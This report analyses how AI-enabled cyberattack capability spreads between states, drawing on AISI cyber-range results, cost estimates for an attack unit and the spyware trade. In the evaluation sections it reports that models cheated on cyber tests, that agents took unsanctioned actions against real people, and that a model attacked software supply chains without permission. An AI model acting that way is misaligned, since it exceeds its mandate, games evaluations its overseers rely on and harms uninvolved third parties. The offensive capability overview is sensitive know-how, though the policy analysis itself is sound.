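# The spread of AI-enabled cyberattack capability between states, and whether smaller countries must buy protection

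## The question and the background it needs

A cyberattack is an attempt to spy on, steal from or disrupt someone else's computer network. Governments have made such attacks for decades, and until recently the most serious ones needed teams of specialists that only a few states could recruit and keep. The shortage of specialists gave everyone else some protection, because many flaws in the world's software went unnoticed when so few people could find them.

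AI models can now do much of this skilled work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could outdo all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first. But the strongest models come from a handful of companies, most of them American, and those companies and their government decide who may use them. Ministers and analysts in several countries have therefore argued, in one form or another, that a country without such models must get protection from someone who has them.

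### How an intrusion proceeds

An attacker first needs a way in. From outside, the attacker learns which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works for the target. One common way in is to send an employee a forged message that persuades them to give up a password or open a harmful file. Another is to use a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

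The first machine an attacker breaks into is rarely the one they want. It may be a receptionist's laptop with few rights on the network. So the attacker tries to gain more rights on that machine, then uses the passwords and connections stored there to reach others, until they get to one that holds the files or controls the equipment they need. As an example of gaining rights, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Moving through a network takes time and leaves traces, so this stage gives defenders many of their best chances to notice an intruder.

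At the end, the attacker copies files out, moves money or stops machines from working, depending on the purpose. Some attacks don't require moving through the network. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it.

A software maker who learns of a vulnerability writes and publishes a patch, which is a correction to the faulty code. The owner of each machine then has to install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the maker does not yet know of it, and so has had zero days to respond. Known vulnerabilities stay dangerous too, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it corrects, and many owners install patches late. The time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has shrunk from months to days,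 and sometimes to hours, according to *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a defence doctrine by Estonian officials and outside experts. To defend against known flaws, a government mostly needs administrators who install patches quickly, but against zero-days it depends on whoever finds the flaw first, who will usually be somebody abroad.

### Spying, theft and disruption

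The steps of an intrusion are much the same whatever the attacker wants, but the harm differs greatly. A spy copies secrets for a government to use, and the victim, who still has the files, may not learn of the loss for years. A thief takes money directly or locks the victim's files and demands a ransom. The scale of such theft is poorly known. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year but warns that the figure is hard to estimate, while Raieste and colleagues refer to estimates in the trillions.

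Disruption means stopping a system or destroying what is on it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two cases from 2017. In the first, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) reached more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England, until a researcher found a way to switch it off. It hit the hospitals by accident, so a country can evidently suffer badly from an attack that wasn't aimed at it. Weeks later, harmful code that the institute traces to a Russia-backed group did even more damage to companies and governments.

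Disruption on this scale is unusual between states. Chesney and Smeets write in *Policy Roundtable* that scholars have largely stopped using "cyber war" to describe what states do to one another's networks, and they ask whether a contest between intelligence services would be a better description. The Estonian authors, whose country came under a national-scale attack in 2007, argue that an adversary campaigning against a parliamentary state wants to make it look broken to its own citizens and seldom wants to destroy it. They add that the adversary keeps each move deniable enough that the state's allies are slow to respond together. A government that asks for protection therefore has to specify the threat, because help with restoring a hospital's computers would not stop a spy who is reading the foreign ministry's mail.

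### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Early chatbots could explain a flaw or write a piece of code, but a person had to do the rest. An AI agent is an AI model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little human direction, which is roughly what an intrusion requires. In 2025, China-linked groups used Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in the first publicly reported large AI-assisted operation, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak's paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted growing evidence of AI in real attacks and found that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By April, the UK's AI Security Institute had assessed a new model as capable of attacks that would take human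 professionals days, according to an assessment quoted by Resilience Media.

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, and Anthropic chose not to release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI soon followed with a limited release of its own cyber model.

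Governments outside the United States noticed that the list of launch partners was American. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments body on 23 April, according to ORF Middle East. Early in May, The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) reported that Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, wanted European companies to have access to such models so that they could protect themselves. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Less than two weeks later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, an order it has since lifted.

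On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. Six agency leaders signed the text, published as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They advised taking needless systems off the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, restricting who can reach critical systems, rehearsing for a breach and using AI in defence. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) described the text as light on details and mostly a restatement of core advice, and the agencies conceded that the actions were "not new". The warning is good evidence of what well-informed officials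 believed in mid-2026, but it contains no measurements that an outsider could check.

On 6 October Anthropic widened access by opening an expanded programme with three tiers. Security professionals who qualify can use its strongest models with fewer restrictions, though the company still decides who qualifies.

### Smaller countries and providers

In this report, a smaller country is a state that builds no frontier models and cannot staff a large cyber force. This includes very different countries, among them middle powers such as Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have rich economies, capable agencies and often AI companies of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea had eight of the notable AI models of 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, and that none of the Korean models matches the best American and Chinese ones.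 Some middle powers also have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

A small state such as Vanuatu has no AI industry and little to trade. Estonia is also small, but it is skilled. It has defended itself against a much larger adversary since 2007, and its experts write doctrine that bigger countries could use. Britain is a borderline case because it fits only half of the definition. Chatham House discusses it alongside the middle powers, and London's leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014, but Britain also runs one of the world's larger cyber forces.

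A provider is a government or company that supplies cyber defence, or the AI models for it, to other countries. Protection is anything a provider supplies that lowers a country's expected harm from cyberattack, such as fixes, monitoring, emergency help or a threat of retaliation. Companies can sell most of this, but a threat of retaliation has to come from a government.

Governments and companies also fail the countries they supply in different ways. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, advises middle powers in an interview with 80,000 Hours to make deals with AI companies where they can, because Washington may go back on an agreement over an unrelated dispute. His example is a British technology deal in which American negotiators brought up food safety standards. But a company answers to its own government. ORF Middle East reports that the White House blocked an early plan by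 Anthropic to extend Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, and notes that no foreign regulator can compel a private American company to grant access.

"Buying" also has to include exchanges that don't involve money. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview after the free trial period at $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 for each million it writes, but these fees may be the smaller part of what a government gives for access. Chatham House lists public data, energy and preferential treatment among the things a country might offer, and Leicht proposes that countries host data centres in return for a guarantee.

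### The argument in six premises

The case that smaller countries must buy protection can be laid out as follows.

1. AI supplies most of what a serious attack needs.
2. That capability will reach many governments and groups.
3. Smaller countries will be worse off for it.
4. They cannot meet the threat with forces of their own.
5. Effective protection exists, and a few providers hold it.
6. It is reliable enough to buy, and nothing else will do.

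Conclusion: smaller countries must buy it.

Offensive cyber capability is the standing ability to enter other people's networks and spy, steal or disrupt there, including the people and organisation this takes. Proliferation is the spread of this capability to governments or groups that lacked it. Proliferation alone does not establish premise 3, because the same models also help defenders. The premise also assumes that attackers will gain more than defenders in the countries concerned. Premise 6 claims both that a provider will be reliable and that a country has no other way to be safe, and either claim could be false on its own.

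Premises 2 and 5 appear to conflict. If AI spreads the means of attack to many groups, why would the means of defence stay with a few providers? The usual answer is timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers widely have the same tools. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that last year's capabilities become cheap but the newest ones do not, and that where attackers and defenders compete, a country needs the best AI, not merely good enough AI. On this account, early access is scarce, and a country would have to buy it again with each new generation of models.

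No one who comes close to this argument defends all six premises. Chatham House reports a case for seeking "protection" through close access to US or Chinese technology, but recommends that middle powers coordinate with one another instead. In February, however, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) included alignment with one of the two superpowers among four recommended paths. Leicht expects the world to divide into countries with and without frontier access, and thinks those with it might be much safer. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* urges Australia to use its American alliance to secure privileged access while also investing in partnerships with countries such as Japan and France. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* makes a narrower argument, that countries that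 can do most things with freely available models may still want assured access to the frontier for a few special capabilities.

The value of early access depends on the gap between the best AI systems and the cheap or open alternatives, which Winter-Levy (2026) calls the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. If the gap is wide and progress is fast, the United States has the means and the motive to ration its best models. If the gap is narrow, countries gain much less by buying early access.

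### What "must" could mean

The word "must" in the conclusion has at least three readings, and evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

If "must" means physical necessity, the claim is that a country that does not buy protection will see its essential systems fail whatever else it does. One country that kept its essential systems running under serious attack without buying protection would refute this. Whether the claim holds also depends on what counts as failure. Raieste and colleagues want a government to decide in advance which functions must never stop, and to make sure that no incident in its other functions is decisive, rather than aim for invulnerability.

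The prudential claim is that buying protection is a government's best available option once it has weighed the drawbacks. Chatham House's February paper takes this view of states with acute security threats or limited technical capacity, for which it says alignment "can be the most rational option". The claim can be true of one country and false of its neighbour. To test it, a government has to compare the harm it expects to avoid with the money it would pay and the dependence it would take on, meaning reliance on a provider whose withdrawal would be damaging and who could not soon be replaced.

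On the remaining reading, a government may have to accept a provider's terms, even if they are poor, because it has no other offer. Brookings describes a similar situation, in which middle powers fall back on frameworks led by Washington because they have not built their own. Such a government also cannot be sure that anyone will sell to it. Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told parliament on 5 May 2026 that the government had no direct access to Mythos, and warned against assuming that it would always get frontier models early.

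## What a cyberattack force needs and which parts AI supplies

The argument for buying protection starts from the claim that AI supplies most of what a serious attack needs. Before AI agents, people who studied cyber forces thought that many of those needs had little to do with code. Max Smeets, a researcher at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, made that case in his book *No Shortcuts*. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), he counts more than 40 states that have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, and warns that few people appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes.

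### The five parts of a capability

Smeets divides an offensive cyber capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and puts people first. A force needs specialists who find vulnerabilities, developers who write code, operators who run the intrusion, and testers and administrators who keep everything working. It also needs many people in non-technical roles. Strategists work out what an operation should achieve, and "targeteers" propose targets and estimate what else an attack might damage. Lawyers review the plans. Analysts who know the country predict how people in the target organisation will react. Some operations also need someone on site. Before the Stuxnet attacks on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic collected intelligence that the United States and Israel used to update and install the code.

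Exploits, especially zero-days, get the most public attention, and Smeets thinks they get too much. He cites a 2016 study by Jason Healey of Columbia University, who estimated that the US government kept "probably dozens" of zero-days a year. Exploits for known vulnerabilities are useful too, especially against industrial equipment, whose owners can be slow to install patches. In December 2016 the Russian group Sandworm used a known flaw in Siemens relays when it cut power to part of Ukraine.

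Tools are the programs an attacker runs once inside a target's network, for example to keep access or collect files. The attacker has to test them beforehand, because a tool that crashes the target's machines reveals the operation. Infrastructure includes the servers, domain names and email accounts an attacker uses to run an operation and usually abandons if the operation fails. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on this kind of infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. A force also needs infrastructure that it keeps between operations, such as practice networks and databases of possible targets. The last part, organisation, covers who may approve an operation and how all these people work together.

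An exploit is only a small part of a cyberattack capability. A government that buys a working zero-day for a brand of mail server still has to learn whether the foreign ministry it wants to spy on uses that server, break in from machines that nobody can trace, and recognise a valuable document in a foreign language once inside. If the ministry notices the intrusion and tells the software's maker, the exploit may soon be useless. Rob Joyce, when he ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, said of large networks that "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days.

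Security industry data support Joyce's view. *Exploits Were Never the Point*, by the pseudonymous blogger arunninghacker, compares several sets of figures. Verizon found exploits in about 20% of breaches, and the security company Mandiant found them in 33% of first entries into a network but only 0.2% of movement within one. These figures cover only detected breaches, so they may leave out the most skilful spies.

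### Why effects are hard to achieve

A force with all five parts may still achieve little. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article, treats cyber operations as a form of subversion, in which a state secretly exploits an adversary's own systems to harm it. This promises a cheap and deniable alternative to force. But staying secret and working through someone else's machines both take effort, and Maschmeyer argues that the effort limits an operation in three respects:

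- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects.
- Intensity combines how badly the operation hurts each target with how many targets it hurts.
- Control is how far the attacker commands the system it has entered, and the effects it produces through that system.

An attacker who gains speed, reach or control tends to lose some of the other two. Someone in a hurry has less time to study the target and will know less about what the attack will do. The 2017 worm that disrupted English hospitals spread quickly and widely, but its makers had very little control over it.

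Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, which included five major disruptive operations. He chose it because a leading cyber power was attacking a much weaker neighbour over many years, so the constraints should have been weakest there, but he found that they still held. This is only one conflict, and Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's “Subversion Trilemma”* that the assessment ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. His study covers manipulation, disruption and damage. It is much less relevant to a government whose main worry is spying, since a spy wants no visible effect.

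Smeets and Maschmeyer both wrote before an AI agent could run an intrusion, so their work shows what a cyberattack force has to do but not how much of it AI can now do.

### What the British tests measured

The most detailed public evidence on AI models' cyber skills comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked them since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete an expert-level task of this kind before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The news site gentic.news reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, so a difference of a few points between two models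 probably means little.

These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion has to link dozens of steps. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers. One, called The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from the first look around to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

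GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. It did so in 2 of 10 runs according to gentic.news, though AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10 runs. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment and which the earlier version had failed. The Decoder reports that a range attempt using 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and less with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

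AISI has also estimated how fast the models are improving. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date. AISI's estimate of the time this length takes to double was 8 months in November 2025 and had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. At those rates, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 or 5.9 a year, respectively.

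Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster curve predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The doubling-time estimate also rests on a small number of models, although it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the models before Mythos Preview is left out. Results for general software work from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

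The scores could be too low or too high. AISI limited each of these tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, but it found that models achieve more with more tokens. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had seen models cheat in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating inflates scores. Neither problem is large enough to account for a rise from almost no success at beginner's tasks to taking over a small network in about two years.

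### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building a harder range and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path deliberately left for models to find. Zorz (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company manages its corporate, administrative and research systems separately. It signs or encrypts internal traffic, keeps a special machine for its administrators, and runs protective software on its computers. Each model started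 on a machine connected to the network, without a password for it. Its only objective was to gain administrator's control over the Windows systems in the research part.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The Decoder reports that Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, so the extra defences were a real obstacle to one of the strongest models of the summer.

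How the Astra models broke in may matter more than how quickly they did it. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on any earlier range. A cyberattack force used to need its most expensive people for this work.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

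- AISI turned off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking.
- Protective software ran automatically, but no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
- A mistake in the router's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent patches.

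The absence of defenders is the most serious of these four conditions, because it removes the part of an intrusion in which attackers are most often caught. Safeguards hold back members of the public, but not a government that has a model without them. The router mistake gave the models roughly what an attacker gets when an employee falls for a forged message. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold, and that its next version will test breaking in from outside separately.

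### From a test range to a defended ministry

In the test, a model had finished once it obtained one administrator's password data. A spy who wanted to read a foreign ministry's mail for a year would only be starting at that point. If the ministry had a competent security team, the spy would still have to find the right mailboxes, copy them without anyone noticing the traffic, and keep access while administrators changed passwords and replaced machines. Zero Energy has no bearing on these tasks, and AISI acknowledges that the test didn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.

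The limited evidence available suggests that AI is still weak at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in every task on attacking networks and every task on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A spy with a 52% chance of passing each of three independent checks would pass all three about one time in seven. This is only a rough guide, because real checks aren't independent and a score on a set of tasks isn't the probability of success in a real network. An attacker can fail any number of times on a test range for only the cost of the tokens, but a failed attempt on the ministry may alert its security team.

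Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. That seems to contradict AISI's view that its own result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The most likely explanation is that "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy follows many recommended practices but lacks some protections that a careful organisation would have, and Irregular may have used a stricter standard.

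A ministry can also be an easier target than the range, because many government networks have plenty of users to deceive and forgotten old systems, while Zero Energy has neither. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve on it. The capabilities are also improving so quickly that a limit found in September may be gone by spring. So far, the public tests support only the claim that a model can do the technical work of taking over a moderately well-defended network that nobody is watching, which is narrower than the claim premise 1 needs.

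### Which parts AI supplies

AI has changed exploits the most of Smeets's five parts. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. If the US government really kept only dozens of zero-days a year in 2016, a government with such a model could soon have a stock that only a superpower had then. Each exploit would probably stay useful for less time, since software makers can use the same models to find flaws in their own code.

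Tools have become cheaper too. The Astra models wrote their own as they worked, and an attacker can also add ready-made software that directs the model and tracks its progress. The American contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap supporting software then closed the gap between the models. This is one contractor's own test, but if the result holds more widely, a force could make up for a weaker model with better tools.

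AI replaces technical specialists before other staff, and those specialists were the hardest to recruit. It can also do much of the translating and sorting that follows a theft of documents. It can supply only part of the target intelligence. A model can quickly collect public information about an organisation's staff and machines, but it can't learn from public sources which official keeps the sensitive file or whether a plant's control room is actually cut off from the internet. According to a review of *No Shortcuts* at American University, carefully aimed operations need significant knowledge of the target, purpose-built tools, and precautions against collateral damage. For some targets, that knowledge will still come from an informant, like the mechanic in Iran.

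AI does little to help a government build covert infrastructure. A model can fill in forms and configure servers, but somebody has to obtain machines and payment accounts that investigators can't connect to the government. Using a company's hosted model can even make secrecy harder, because the company may keep a record of the whole operation. The company can also close the attacker's account. A government can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if it accepts a somewhat weaker model.

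Organisation remains almost entirely human work. A model can draft a legal opinion, but it can't give an operation legal authority, and a minister who approves an attack is still accountable for its effects. Technical skill also doesn't determine whether an attack is worth making. Smeets imagines an American operation that wipes an Iranian oil company's servers perfectly but doesn't change Iranian policy. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient and let them operate at larger scale, but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

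Some practitioners would give organisation much less weight. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, recently endorsed the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that "all offensive problems are technical problems". If so, a machine that solves technical problems supplies nearly everything an attacker needs. The saying fits a ransomware gang well, because the gang can attack whichever company is vulnerable and doesn't mind being noticed, so it needs no targeteers or lawyers. It applies less to a government that wants one particular result and wants to avoid a diplomatic crisis. Even for gangs, AI has so far mostly lowered the cost of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's observation that none of the weaknesses exploited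 in recent AI-assisted attacks were new.

AI changes Maschmeyer's trilemma but doesn't remove it. If the need for skilled labour made attackers choose between speed and care, a model that does days of expert work overnight should ease that choice, and an attacker could run many such models against many targets at once. That would increase both speed and intensity, but control may get worse. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber test AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It also found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack corrupts a program that many others install, so its effects can spread far beyond the target. Commanders who need an operation to stay limited and deniable would have good reason to keep a person in charge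 of each step, which would lose some of the added speed.

### What a small unit would cost

The rough calculation below shows what this could mean for a government's budget. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions, except for the price of a model run, which is the $168 median from Zero Energy, and the infrastructure cost per campaign, which is Fancy Bear's $95,000, rounded up.

A hypothetical unit of 20 people runs four campaigns a year, each against one foreign organisation. Twelve do technical work, and the other eight handle target analysis, languages, law, planning and management. Each person costs $120,000 a year. The unit also pays $600,000 for exploits and tools, $200,000 for a practice network and $100,000 per campaign for covert infrastructure. With AI, four technical staff supervise the models, the bill for exploits and tools falls to $150,000, and each campaign uses 100 model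 runs.

| Yearly cost in thousands of dollars (illustrative) | Before AI, 4 campaigns | With AI, 4 campaigns | With AI, 12 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 1,440 | 480 | 480 |
| Other staff | 960 | 960 | 2,880 |
| Exploits and tools | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Practice network | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Covert infrastructure | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Model runs | 0 | 67 | 202 |
| **Total** | **3,600** | **2,257** | **5,112** |
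| **Per campaign** | **900** | **564** | **426** |

The yearly cost of the same four campaigns falls by 37%. Model runs make up only 3% of the new total, so their price has little effect on the saving. A defended network would require more and longer runs, but even if the runs cost ten times as much, the unit would still save about a fifth.

The unit could instead use the freed capacity to run more campaigns. If twelve campaigns need three times as many analysts, linguists, lawyers and planners as four, as in the last column, the cost per campaign falls by about half. If AI also let the original eight people in those roles handle all twelve campaigns, the cost per campaign would fall by 70%, to about $266,000. So once the technical work is cheap, further savings depend mainly on these staff, whose work AI has changed least.

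An attacker who doesn't care whom an operation hurts can do without the eight other staff and the practice network. Four campaigns would then cost $2.44 million before AI and about $1.1 million with it, a fall of 55% instead of 37%. Premise 1 is therefore close to true for attackers who will settle for any poorly monitored network, but it is still unproven for a state that wants to read one well-defended ministry's mail undetected.

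## How cyberattack capability spread between states before AI

Premise 2 of the argument is that many governments and groups will gain the means to carry out a serious cyberattack. Much of that spread happened before AI agents existed. Governments bought tools from companies, stole them, reused ones that other governments had lost, and hired people who had trained in another country's intelligence service.

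Offensive cyber capability can spread by sale, leak, copying or independent development. One working exploit doesn't amount to a capability. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, counts skills as part of a capability too.

### What spreads

People use "proliferation" for four different events:

- A tool changes hands when a government or group gets a copy of an exploit or program, whether it bought, stole or found it.
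- Know-how spreads when more people learn to find vulnerabilities, write tools or run operations.
- A government buys access as a service when a company supplies the break-in and keeps it working, and the government mainly chooses the targets.
- Use is an actual operation against someone.

If a state's supplier disappeared, what the state had left a year later would depend on what it had received. A copied tool would still run, but it would work on fewer machines as their owners installed patches. A state that had bought only access would have almost nothing. Know-how would remain, and the people who had it could teach others. A state's use of cyberattacks is a poor guide to what it could do without a supplier, because a state with a large force may hold back while a state with none may hire a company.

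Estimates of how many countries have cyberattack capability depend on what counts as capability. Smeets found more than 40 states with a military cyber command, while intelligence officials put the number that have bought spyware at about 100. A foreign ministry faces the same problem whether the neighbour reading its phones built its tools or rents them, but a neighbour that rents can lose its access if the vendor closes or refuses to renew.

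### How this differs from nuclear proliferation

Governments have spent decades trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and only nine states have them. Cyberattack tools differ from nuclear weapons in four ways that determine how well controls on their spread can work.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cyberattack tools |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | High, because each weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium | Close to zero, and the supplier keeps the original |
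| Verification | Inspectors can measure nuclear material, and sensors can detect tests | Inspectors can't count hidden files, and defensive researchers hold similar ones |
| Shelf life | Decades, with maintenance | Until the target's owner installs a patch |
| Secrecy | Rivals usually know the weapons exist, which is how they deter | An exploit loses much of its value once the target knows of it |

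Nuclear controls work largely by tracking materials that are rare and hard to make. Cyberattacks require no such materials, so governments try to control companies, money and people instead. An attack can also give the weapon to others, since the victim or a security company may capture the code and study it.

Exploits have a short shelf life, which makes their spread somewhat easier to control. A government that bought one last year may need another this year, so an exporting state gets repeated chances to refuse. Cyberattack and bomb-making are most alike in their need for know-how, because a government can have a bomb design or a set of stolen exploits and still lack the people to make it work.

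### Spyware and its government customers

The most visible part of the trade is phone spyware, which secretly copies messages and can turn on a microphone. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The customer, usually a police force or intelligence agency, chooses a phone, and the vendor's software breaks into it. When Apple or Google fixes the flaw the software relied on, the vendor has to find or buy another. Chatham House (2024) observes that intrusion has become attractive because phones and cloud services now hold so much information, and that many countries have turned to commercial suppliers for it.

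Bangladesh twice acquired surveillance technology through intermediaries, without needing to train anyone to find vulnerabilities. Although it bans direct trade with Israel, it acquired Israeli-made technology in 2018 through resellers in Hungary and Thailand, according to *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), an Atlantic Council study of the spyware market. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware. Intellexa's reseller sold the product to a broker, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands.

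Britain's NCSC estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade (The Record, *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*). Michael Casey, then head of the US government's counterintelligence centre, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the number was "nearly 100". By April 2026 the British estimate was also about 100, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*, which relays a Politico Europe report. These estimates draw on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check them. The 2026 figure covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a wider category than spyware, so part of the rise since 2023 may reflect the broader definition.

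The number of customers indicates how widely access has spread, but it counts a country that once bought a licence for a few phones the same as one that monitors thousands. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services* reports that the NCSC believes some commercial capabilities rival those of state-linked groups. The agency also estimated that the commercial intrusion sector doubles every ten years, according to ITPro's *UK leads international efforts to tackle 'hackers for hire'*. That is about 7% a year, which is fast for an industry but slow compared with the growth in AI models' cyber skills.

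The Atlantic Council's first *Mythical Beasts* study, in 2024, traced 435 entities on the supply side of the spyware market, in 42 countries. The second edition, from September 2025, covered 561 in 46 countries, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. Most of these entities don't make spyware, since the total includes investors, holding companies and individuals. The second edition lists only four new vendors, against 34 new investors and 55 new individuals, so much of the increase may come from better research into who owns and runs the companies. The United States had the most investors, with 31, followed by Israel with 26 and Italy with 12.

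### Brokers and the price of an exploit

Spyware vendors find some vulnerabilities themselves, but they and some governments also buy exploits from brokers, who buy them from researchers. A broker usually sells a single component, whereas a reseller sells a finished product and may add training and technical support.

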